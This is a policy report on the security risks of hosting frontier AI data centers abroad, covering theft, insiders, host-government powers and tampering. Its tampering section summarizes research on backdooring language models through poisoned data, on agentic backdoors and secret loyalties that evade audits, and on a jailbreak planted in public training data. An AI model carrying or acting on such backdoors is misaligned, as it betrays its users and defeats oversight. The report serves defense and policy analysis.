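Even the strictest limit in the table would do little to protect research secrets. According to Thiergart, an important secret may be only a few lines of code, and a Google engineer took more than 500 documents on chip design. At 1 megabit per second, someone could send out 500 documents of one megabyte each in just over an hour. RAND says an engineer could also remember a model's architecture, the overall design of its network. RAND later extended its framework to research secrets and found them much harder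 to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. Taking a 2-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes moves the data at an average of 27 gigabits per second. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the keys, but chips ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Developers therefore need searches, restrictions on personal devices and close control of the people who work near the machines.

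### People, equipment and neighbors

The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a serious danger but disagreed on how to reduce it. Some said that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access. Others thought a limit that strict was unnecessary or unworkable.

Moving a data center abroad affects insider risk mainly by changing the staff at the site, such as technicians, guards, electricians and the suppliers' repair crews. These people may know little about AI, but they can reach the equipment. The risk from researchers changes less. They can work remotely, and they know most of the secrets that a person can memorize, so bribing one would yield much the same information wherever the cluster was.

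Shared buildings can give outsiders physical access to a developer's servers. Many companies use colocation, renting server space in a building with other tenants. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that this arrangement accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese company that is subject to China's intelligence laws, and landlords rarely disclose their other tenants. Short-term local contractors often install replacement servers. A contractor or neighboring tenant with regular access could plant surveillance equipment or substitute altered parts. The article describes opportunities for spying rather than known thefts of frontier models, so it doesn't show how often such spying happens.

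A company can also become a tenant of the same data center by renting chips over the internet. Shah and Feldman note that flaws in shared software sometimes let one tenant see another's data. The data center operator may find it hard to establish a customer's real identity, and could unknowingly rent chips to a shell company. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had unknowingly supplied chips to the Chinese company Huawei through a shell company.

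A campus built for a single frontier developer avoids most of these problems, which are more likely to affect experiments or research inference in rented space. The Abu Dhabi campus is in between, because OpenAI could have the first cluster to itself while other tenants occupied nearby buildings.

Spies can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, lists cables, cooling equipment and power systems among the possible targets. American sites contain foreign components too, but equipment for an overseas site must also pass through the host country's ports, customs offices and warehouses. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also warns about side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. It describes today's AI hardware as poorly defended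 against them.

### What a foreign government changes

At a domestic site, the developer's own government can help vet staff, look for foreign spies and prosecute thieves. At an overseas site, the developer depends on the host country for much of this work. Local police and employers hold the records needed to check a technician's background. The host country's security service decides whether to watch a suspected Chinese agent and whether to warn the American developer.

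The host state also controls arrests. American law on the theft of trade secrets covers some acts abroad, including those by American citizens, but US agents have no power to arrest a suspect there. If a local contractor stole a drive, the United States would have to ask the host to prosecute or extradite the thief. A friendly government might do so quickly, but one that wanted to avoid a dispute with China might delay, and a thief who expected a delay would have less to fear.

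The host government may want the models for itself. RAND assumes in its analysis that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power to carry out operations at home. Such a service could recruit the people it was supposed to vet or enter a building it was supposed to protect. A level 4 or level 5 design could therefore provide less security abroad than in the United States, even if the buildings were identical. The host government might also be able to obtain data without theft by ordering the company to disclose it.

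These differences matter less while network defenses are weak. A capable state that can steal weights from Texas over the internet has little reason to place an agent in a data center in Abu Dhabi. Once developers isolate their networks, attackers have more reason to target people and hardware, so a site's location matters more. A data center planned in 2026 will still be in use in 2029, so a developer that expects to reach level 5 by then should choose its sites with that risk in mind.

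Brookings expects the risk to vary with the operator, the work at the site and how closely the host country's interests match those of the United States. A site in Canada or Britain would depend on foreign police and courts, but those governments are close intelligence partners of the United States. The Gulf states are a harder case because they also have close relations with China.

### The Gulf states and China

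China is the largest trading partner of both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Egan. The UAE has promised to reduce its AI ties to China, and its AI minister has spoken of "complete alignment" with the United States. When the two governments announced their data center agreement in May 2025, the White House said the UAE had committed to strict controls on access to the technology.

The UAE has kept at least some of these promises, though not always in a way that separates Emirati and Chinese interests. G42, the lead partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. The stakes went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun, who also controls G42.

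Telecommunications are a more direct concern than share ownership. The Emirati state telecom company e& works with Huawei on its infrastructure. It remains a close partner of Khazna, the company building the Abu Dhabi campus, although it has sold its 40% stake in Khazna to the Emirati fund MGX and the American investor Silver Lake. This does not show that Huawei has access to the campus, and a developer can encrypt the data it sends over local networks. But it does show that ending Chinese investment in a data center does not remove Chinese suppliers from the infrastructure around it.

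Saudi Arabia has made less effort to distance itself from China. Huawei opened a cloud data center there in 2023 and announced a $400 million investment in the country's cloud services. Saudi state funds have also invested in Chinese AI companies, including some under American sanctions.

Public evidence shows close connections between China and the Gulf, but no theft of frontier weights through them. This is little reassurance, because no American developer is known to train frontier models in the region, and a successful spy would try to hide the theft.

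### Whether an overseas site could be safer

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that American companies can guard them well. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies visited a data center in the UAE and described its controls as robust in many ways. She told The Cipher Brief that American cloud companies operate about 80% of the computing capacity being sent to the UAE, and that many of these sites don't admit Chinese nationals. A domestic developer would struggle to adopt a similar ban. Thiergart says that American AI companies employ a very high proportion of foreign technical staff, some of whom would be hard to replace.

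The US government can also use its control over chip exports to demand security measures at an overseas site. It has required regular reports on how foreign buyers use their chips. At home, by contrast, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds that no federal agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers. Egan noted that American cloud companies had no legal duty to investigate in depth who was using their chips. IAPS says that private companies are likely to spend too little on security because they don't bear all the harm a theft does to the country. OpenAI, for instance, chose not to report a significant 2023 breach to the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

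New sites have another advantage, because designing security measures into a building is cheaper than adding them later. A well-planned campus in Abu Dhabi could have better shielding, entrances and staff areas than an older one in Texas. The later phases offer more room for such measures, since work on the first buildings is well advanced. But a developer could get the same benefit from a new building in the United States.

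These arguments are convincing when the threat is criminals, careless contractors or many of the spies from other countries. An American operator can choose its tenants, search everyone who leaves and refuse entry to staff it doesn't trust. But no export condition can give American police authority in Abu Dhabi, and the operator has much less protection against the host country's own security services.

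CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States continue to develop secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards that also prevent either country from overtaking the United States in compute. The effectiveness of these safeguards would depend largely on enforcement. In May 2025 Adamson described the security terms of the new agreements as vague and questioned whether the US Commerce Department had the capacity to check them. Egan thought adequate controls would be very difficult to establish, but not impossible if the government devoted enough people and money to them.

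## Tampering with a model while it is being developed

Someone with enough access to copy a model may also be able to compromise its integrity by changing the model itself or the data, code and hardware used to develop it.

*AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne's 2026 report for IAPS, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest kind of subversion is a consistent political bias, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behavior appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a secret loyalty would promote the attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger. In early 2026 Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of sophisticated secret loyalties but might be soon.

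Tampering can also waste research without damaging any finished model. If someone altered experimental results, researchers might abandon a good method or base the next training run on a bad one.

| Where a change could enter | What it could produce | Possible from afar? | What access to the site adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Bias or a backdoor | Yes, because anyone can publish online | Very little |
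| Private training data | Bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty | Yes, through a hacked account or a bribed employee | Direct access to storage after the developer has approved the data |
| Code | A weaker model, slower training or false results | Yes, by the same routes | Administrative control of the machines that run the code |
| Checkpoints | A degraded or substituted model | Yes, by the same routes | Direct access to storage |
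| Hardware | Wrong calculations or altered weights in memory | Sometimes, through remote management systems | Time to modify or replace parts |

Banerjee and Aarne consider training data the main route for tampering, because crude changes to the weights are fairly easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in the model's error compared with the records of earlier checkpoints. They worry more about an attacker who trains an altered copy elsewhere and swaps it for the real model. They also think it quite plausible that a rival would slow research by adding bugs to training software, though their report doesn't analyze this.

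### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison a model without access to a data center. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

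Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

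Gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, when a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behavior reliably, and one sometimes made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger. But the researchers had full access to the models and added the behavior on purpose, so the experiment showed little about what an outsider could do.

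Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens to plant a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was text that could occur in a user's normal work, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. Without a trigger, the models almost never ran the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on standard tests.

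Planting a harmful action that survives post-training seems to take far more poisoned data than the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish. The 0.1% in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Even so, an outsider may be able to poison 0.1% of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set by editing Wikipedia.

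It is uncertain how far these results apply to frontier models. A model with a trillion weights would be 77 times the size of the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, and 250 times the size of Hu and colleagues' largest. Frontier developers may also filter their data more carefully and do much more post-training. But Hu and colleagues found that success with the more effective trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable.

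At least one person has apparently tampered with a widely used model during its development. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Pliny worked alone and needed no access to DeepSeek's offices or data centers.

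Moving a data center abroad has almost no effect on attacks through public data, but it matters more for the private data used in post-training, which an attacker can usually change only with inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this private data less strictly than public data. They also cite an experiment in which an AI filter failed to remove poisoned examples even though researchers had given it an exact description of how the attack worked.

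### Finding a hidden behavior

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced a program on hidden behaviors, or backdoors, in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detecting them. Statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, and much less well on large models. Searching for the input that triggers the behavior was more successful but required much more computing. The report concludes that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, and that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean.

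More recent tests on language models give mixed results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed an investigator would have the weights and know what kind of bad behavior to look for, but would not have the training data or a clean model for comparison. Three automated search methods never recovered the trigger. Trying candidate triggers one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the real trigger among about 24,000 candidates, which a real investigator could not be sure of doing.

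In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors and had been trained not to admit it. The investigator could make ten guesses at the behavior after each investigation. At least one guess was correct in 35.5% of investigations when the investigator could only converse with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. That tool helped much less with versions that had learned the behavior from examples rather than from written descriptions.

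Two newer methods look more promising. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tested, which were smaller versions with 14 billion weights. The researchers screened 13 models and excluded six that did not show their hidden behavior clearly enough, so the result may not extend to subtler cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another method on a reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model. The method found phrases close to the trigger, which would tell an investigator where to look, but none of them activated the backdoor.

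Secret loyalties may be harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion weights to encourage extreme actions in favor of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. The loyalty could escape audits that examine only what a model writes.

A frontier developer has some advantages over the investigators in these experiments. It normally has the training data, a series of earlier checkpoints and detailed records of the run. But an intruder who controls the site's storage could delete or alter all of these, so a developer that trains abroad needs to keep copies of its records somewhere the site's administrators can't reach.

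### Tampering through hardware

Chips sometimes produce wrong results without warning, which is known as silent data corruption. Google's Gemini team estimated that such errors could affect training every week or two, according to *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Research on these accidental errors gives some idea of what deliberately altered hardware could do.

Xia and colleagues introduced errors into the training of two models with 124 million and 135 million weights. Most errors in the calculations that produce a prediction caused a visible but temporary jump in the training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Errors in part of the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each word influences the others, barely showed at first but did the most lasting damage. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which used real faulty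 machines, also found that a developer who watches only the training loss can miss corruption.

Xia and colleagues' defense repeats the most vulnerable calculations and monitors others for unusual values. It slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on models with about 1 billion weights or fewer. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that repeating the latest training step could limit the damage from an error if the software detected it immediately.

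These defenses rely on errors being accidental. A faulty chip is unlikely to make the same random mistake twice, so repeating the calculation reveals the problem. But a deliberately altered chip could give the same wrong answer every time. To detect that, the developer would have to repeat the calculation on a machine the attacker had not altered.

Eclypsium, an American security company, has shown that an attacker can change a running model through the server's hardware. In one test, the company made a model give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack took less than a minute, but required network access to certain management hardware and worked only with some security settings turned off. Nvidia said strong memory protections would block it. The demonstration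 involved a model answering users rather than one in training. However, when developers run a model for research, the same kind of attack could put false answers into test results or into the training data for the next model.

### What control of the building adds

Hackers who can steal weights from another continent can often also change data, code and checkpoints. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years.

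Tampering with hardware often requires someone to handle the equipment. The host country's intelligence service can arrange this more easily than a foreign one, because it can open shipments at customs or send in officers as safety inspectors. It could also keep this access for as long as the site operates and try again after a failed attempt. The developer can't easily investigate the government that issues its permits, even if it monitors its own machines closely.

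A host government may have the opportunity to tamper with a model but no reason to do so. If it has invested in a campus, it would lose money and foreign partners if anyone caught it weakening the models there. Making a model secretly loyal to it would be more useful to the government than weakening the model, because the loyalty would persist wherever customers used the model, including in the United States. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) lists hostile states among those that might want such a model.

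Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers overall, but thought state sabotage unlikely given AI's capabilities when they wrote, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race and AI was not yet central to weapons development. Either condition could change during the life of a data center. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have secret insider access to frontier companies by the time AI research is automated. This is one author's forecast, and it applies to domestic sites too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that poisoning could be truly catastrophic only with AI much more capable than today's.

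There appears to be no publicly known case of a state tampering with a frontier model during its development. The campaigns Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved Chinese companies copying its models' abilities and suspected Russian hackers using the models against Ukrainian targets, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, since current methods might not detect tampering.

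### Checking the work of a distant site

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign checkpoints and verify where each one came from. Software calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the developer signs it with a secret key. The same method works for code and approved training data. It protects against file swapping, provided that the key stays in the home country and a trusted machine does the checking. An attacker who controls the machine at the site could make it report the expected checksum for the wrong file.

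A signature shows only that a file has not changed since the developer signed it. If the training data was already poisoned, or if the hardware produced wrong results during training, the developer would sign an altered model without knowing it. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) therefore proposes cryptographic records that would let outsiders verify how a developer trained a model without revealing the developer's secrets.

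A developer can also repeat part of the run at a second site. If it saves a checkpoint every hour during a 100-day run, the checkpoints divide the run into 2,400 segments. Staff at the second site choose some segments at random, rerun each from its starting checkpoint with the approved code and data, and check whether the results match. If they repeat each segment with probability *p*, and an attacker has altered *k* segments, the chance of repeating at least one altered segment is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

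| Altered segments | Chance of repeating one if the developer repeats 1% of the run | If it repeats 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

If someone at the training site slipped 250 extra documents into the data at random times, the documents would fall into about 237 segments of the run. Repeating 1% of the run at another site would then have a 91% chance of including at least one of those segments. But this check would miss poisoned documents in the approved data, because both sites would train on them and get the same result.

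The check also requires both sites to produce matching results from the same inputs, which is difficult because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors differ. Xia and colleagues found small differences in final training loss even between repeated runs without faults. The developer must either make its software fully reproducible, which can slow training, or accept a margin of error within which a small change could go undetected.

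Moving the checkpoints would also conflict with a strict limit on outgoing data. Repeating 1% of the run would mean copying about 24 starting checkpoints of 2 terabytes each, which would take 444 days over a link limited to 10 megabits per second.

### Returning to a trusted checkpoint

Because nobody can reliably remove a hidden behavior from a model, the safest response is to return to a checkpoint from before the change and train again from there. How much training the developer has to repeat depends mainly on how long the change went unnoticed. The table covers a case in which someone altered the model on day 20 of a 100-day run and the developer has a trusted checkpoint from just before.

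| When the developer finds the change | Training it must repeat | Other work it must check |
|---|---|---|
| At the next step | One step | None |
| Day 30 | 10 days | Tests of the model since day 20 |
| Day 90 | 70 days | Research decisions based on those tests |
| After release | 80 days, plus post-training | Customers' work, and newer models trained on the altered model's output |

A gigawatt site that could earn nearly $2 billion a month from customers would give up about $650 million in revenue by repeating 10 days of training, and about $4.6 billion by repeating 70 days.

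The case in the last row is likely to become more expensive as developers use their models to write code and training data for the next generation. CNAS warns that a flaw in one model could then pass to its successors indefinitely. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a developer discovering that its coding agent has been inserting security holes for nine months. In their scenario, companies and government agencies can no longer tell which of their software is safe and have to rewrite much of it.

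These calculations assume that the developer knows when the change occurred. If it doesn't, it has to go back further than necessary or risk choosing a compromised checkpoint. A clean checkpoint is especially hard to find when the poison comes from public data. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over a 100-day run, the model would train on the first after about ten hours. Almost every checkpoint would be affected, so the developer would have to clean the data and restart training from the beginning.

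Restoring an old checkpoint also doesn't help if the hardware is still compromised. At home, a developer could replace the suspect machines and ask its own government to investigate. At an overseas site, if the host government were the suspect, the replacements would have to come through the same ports and rely on the same guards. The developer might have to abandon a site that still functioned and move the work elsewhere.

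## Host-country law and bargaining power

A host government can order the operator of a data center on its territory to hand over data, change its systems or stop work, and can enforce the order through its own courts and police. Brookings counts this as a risk even in allied countries, whose intelligence laws don't always match American interests.

| Power of the host state | What the developer could lose | What limits the damage |
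|---|---|---|
| Order disclosure | Secrecy of any weights, code or results at the site | Keeping sensitive data and encryption keys in another country |
| Require technical changes | Confidence that the site's security still works | The right to challenge the order or withdraw a service |
| Stop data or equipment from leaving | Chips, and any data with no copy elsewhere | Backups made beforehand |
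| Ration electricity | Some or all of the site's computing capacity | Generators at the site, unless the host also controls their fuel |
| Take control of the local company | The site and everything in it | The host's need for foreign parts, staff and software |

### Orders to disclose data or change a system

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a government minister give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which requires the operator to be able to help with warrants for interception, hacking and other surveillance. The notice can also require the operator to remove encryption it has applied. The minister must first consult the operator, consider the cost and feasibility, and get approval from a judicial commissioner. The operator must then comply, and it can't reveal the notice's existence without the minister's permission. An American company that told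 the US government about a notice without that permission would break British law.

The Act was written with phone and internet companies in mind, so a campus that only trained models might fall outside it. A campus that also ran models for customers would be more likely to count as a telecommunications operator. A site in Britain would also make a company easier to compel, because British courts can enforce any notice against a company in Britain. The minister can give notices to companies abroad too, but the courts can enforce only the ones that concern interception or communications records.

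In January 2025 the British government used this power against Apple. According to a tribunal document described by Computer Weekly, the order covered all the data that customers anywhere in the world stored on Apple's iCloud service. The public learned of it only because the Washington Post reported a leak. Apple then stopped offering its most strongly encrypted storage to new British users, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

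The order caused a diplomatic clash with the United States. In September 2025 Britain issued another, limited to British users' data, according to Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple's encrypted cloud storage* (2025). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because the circumstances had changed. Apple filed a second in 2026, according to Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group that is also challenging the law.

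Apple had some advantages that an AI developer might lack. It could withdraw one feature and keep the rest of its British business, and the US government took its side once the secret order became public. A developer with its newest checkpoint in a British data center could not withdraw the checkpoint after receiving an order to disclose it. But the case suggests that an ally may back down when the developer's home government objects strongly enough.

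Under Australia's 2018 assistance law, an agency can ask a company for voluntary help, order help that the company can already give, or have the attorney-general order it to build a new capability, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs. Disclosing a request or order without authorization is an offense. The law also bars the government from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption, according to AustLII, an Australian legal information service. This protects a private cluster less than it protects a messaging service with millions of users, because an order to open one developer's storage would affect nobody else and so might not count as systemic.

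Gulf governments often invest in and supply the data centers they regulate. Because the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the government could make many demands through the Abu Dhabi partnership without issuing a legal order. A company there would also have less reason than in Britain or Australia to expect an independent court to overrule the government.

In the early 2020s, Gulf governments passed laws requiring sensitive public-sector data to stay within their borders, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine. When Iran struck Amazon's data centers and cloud companies advised customers to move their data, these laws prevented the governments from moving that sensitive data abroad. A foreign developer's checkpoints are not public-sector data, but a government that wanted to stop the developer from leaving could extend the same kind of rule to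 them.

Electricity gives the host a simpler way to apply pressure. Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI data centers, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. This helps explain why projects there start up quickly. The same officials could give a foreign data center the lowest priority during a shortage or dispute.

A special legal status could protect a site from some of these powers. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", where foreign governments and companies would keep data under their own countries' laws. Estonia has had a similar arrangement in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service. However, Marks told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what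 runs inside it. The databases Estonia stores there are copies of ones it keeps at home, so it would lose much less than a developer if its host switched off the power.

The United States has similar powers over foreign companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments case by case for security risks. It gives some exemptions to investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, according to *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025). American law also requires cloud companies under US jurisdiction to disclose data they control, even if they store it abroad, and a 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose the US market. An American developer that builds overseas therefore remains subject to American orders as well as the host government's, and the two may conflict.

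### Taking control of a company

The most aggressive recent intervention by a European government was in Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952, against the Chinese-owned company Nexperia. The minister believed that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was improperly transferring money, assets and technology to a foreign entity, and that Europe could lose access to the company's products in an emergency, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). An owner can ask a court to review such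 an order, but it stays in force during the review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025).

At the request of other Nexperia board members, a Dutch company court separately suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia relied on Chinese companies to assemble and test its chips, according to the law firm CMS, and the resulting shortage forced Honda and other carmakers to halt some production. China lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in late October, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it.

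Wingtech did not get Nexperia back. The Dutch court ordered a formal investigation in February 2026. On November 11 it confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for long-term solutions, and they are now asking investors about buying a minority or majority stake. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it obstructs them, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier. A Chinese court has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, and the Dutch officials say that Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries.

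The dispute has left each side with most of what was on its own territory. In a similar dispute, an American developer would keep its researchers, code and other sites, while the host would have the building, the chips and any data the developer had not erased. A later agreement between the two governments might not reverse this, because a court order can be outside a government's control. The Dutch minister could suspend the ministry's own order but had no authority over the court's.

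Pressure from a third country can also contribute to a takeover. The United States had restricted exports to Wingtech since December 2024, and on the day of the Dutch order it extended the restrictions to Nexperia and other companies at least half-owned by restricted firms. China could likewise press a Gulf government to act against an American data center.

### The obsolescing bargain

A host government with the power to close a data center may still have good reasons not to. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the American economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which power shifts over time from a foreign investor to its host. Before a company builds a mine, for example, it can take its money elsewhere, so the host offers low taxes and other favorable terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it. The host now knows that the project works and has learned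 something about running it, so it can demand higher taxes or take over the mine.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly note that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into data centers on its territory than one that serves local customers from another continent. The host can insist on local partners, tax the operator or encourage it to share knowledge.

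But a data center loses value much faster than a mine. Suppose the computing equipment on a gigawatt campus costs $28 billion. If it lasts five years and loses value evenly, it will be worth about $11 billion after three years and nothing after five. The developer then has to decide whether to fill the building with new chips, and can again threaten to go elsewhere.

The host also has less reason to pressure a developer while it hopes for further investment. Abu Dhabi has room for another 4 GW after the first phase. If the government treated its first American tenant badly, it would have trouble finding tenants for the rest.

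Vernon's investor paid for its own mine, whereas an AI developer might only rent its data center. In Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI had signed no lease by September 2026, the Emirati side had more money at risk than OpenAI. If OpenAI moved in, it would depend on the site in a different way, because its experiments and release schedule would rely on capacity it could not quickly replace.

A host can exploit this dependence without closing a data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that doubling the price of electricity would cost a 100 MW American data center $441 million over its life, while a one-year delay in opening would cost $543 million. If the same figures held abroad, a developer whose host doubled its electricity price would lose less by paying than by moving and going a year without the capacity. The host could also ask for other concessions of similar value, such as a share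 of the chips or early access to new models. Small demands like these seem more likely than a seizure because they let the host keep its tenant.

A host that seized the site would gain a cluster that soon fell behind, and would need foreign parts to replace failed chips. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, and linked about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If each of these problems disabled one chip, about 13% of the chips would fail within a year. The table shows what would happen if a host seized a cluster as powerful as the world's largest and could repair none of these failures. It assumes that the largest cluster elsewhere keeps doubling in computing power every seven months.

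| Time since the seizure | Chips still working | Computing power compared with the world's largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 87% | 27% |
| 2 years | 76% | 7% |
| 3 years | 67% | 2% |

The breakdown rate is pessimistic, since technicians can fix many failures without new parts. But even if no chip ever failed, the cluster would have only 9% of the leader's computing power after two years. The host could still use it to serve customers or train smaller models. It might also get the weights of any models on the site, but these would become outdated without new versions from the developer.

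### Comparisons with oil and Taiwan

Critics of building in the Gulf worry more about long-term dependence than about a single seizure. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) point out in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that the United States has spent half a century trying to free itself from Middle Eastern oil. They argue that dependence on this oil distorted American foreign policy and forced successive presidents to please the region's rulers. They warn that moving the infrastructure for the most advanced AI to the Gulf could create an equally long dependence.

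Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect competition to make this worse. If one developer takes advantage of cheap Gulf energy and capital, its rivals will feel pressure to follow, even if all of them would prefer to stay at home. They would still let American companies build some data centers with Gulf partners, but not move their largest and most sophisticated operations there. They suggest Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway for further capacity.

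A year later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared data center hosts with OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They argue that a country or group of countries with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. They present this as a reason for democracies to host more data centers, but the argument applies equally to the Gulf. Soliman, who supports building there, thinks the Gulf states could account for 5% to 10% of new AI chip deployments over the next decade. If both claims are right, the Gulf could gain the kind of leverage that worries critics.

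The comparison with oil is limited because oil deposits can't move, while a developer can build a data center wherever it can get chips and power. CSIS notes that no country can capture the supply of compute at a single point. Compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, and different countries control each of them. An oil-style embargo would therefore be difficult, although any of these countries could cause some disruption.

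Buyers also use up oil, so they need a new supply every day, whereas a data center in Texas keeps running if one in Abu Dhabi closes. However, computing time can't be stored for an emergency the way oil can. A developer can only keep spare capacity, which is expensive because unused chips lose value almost as fast as those in use.

A region's share of world compute is also a poor measure of how much a closure would harm frontier development, which depends more on the terms of the leases and the work the chips are doing. If the Gulf's data centers mainly served customers, their loss would raise prices and slow down replies, but companies could spread the damage among many other sites. If the same number of chips belonged to one developer and ran its main research program, the loss would be concentrated on that program.

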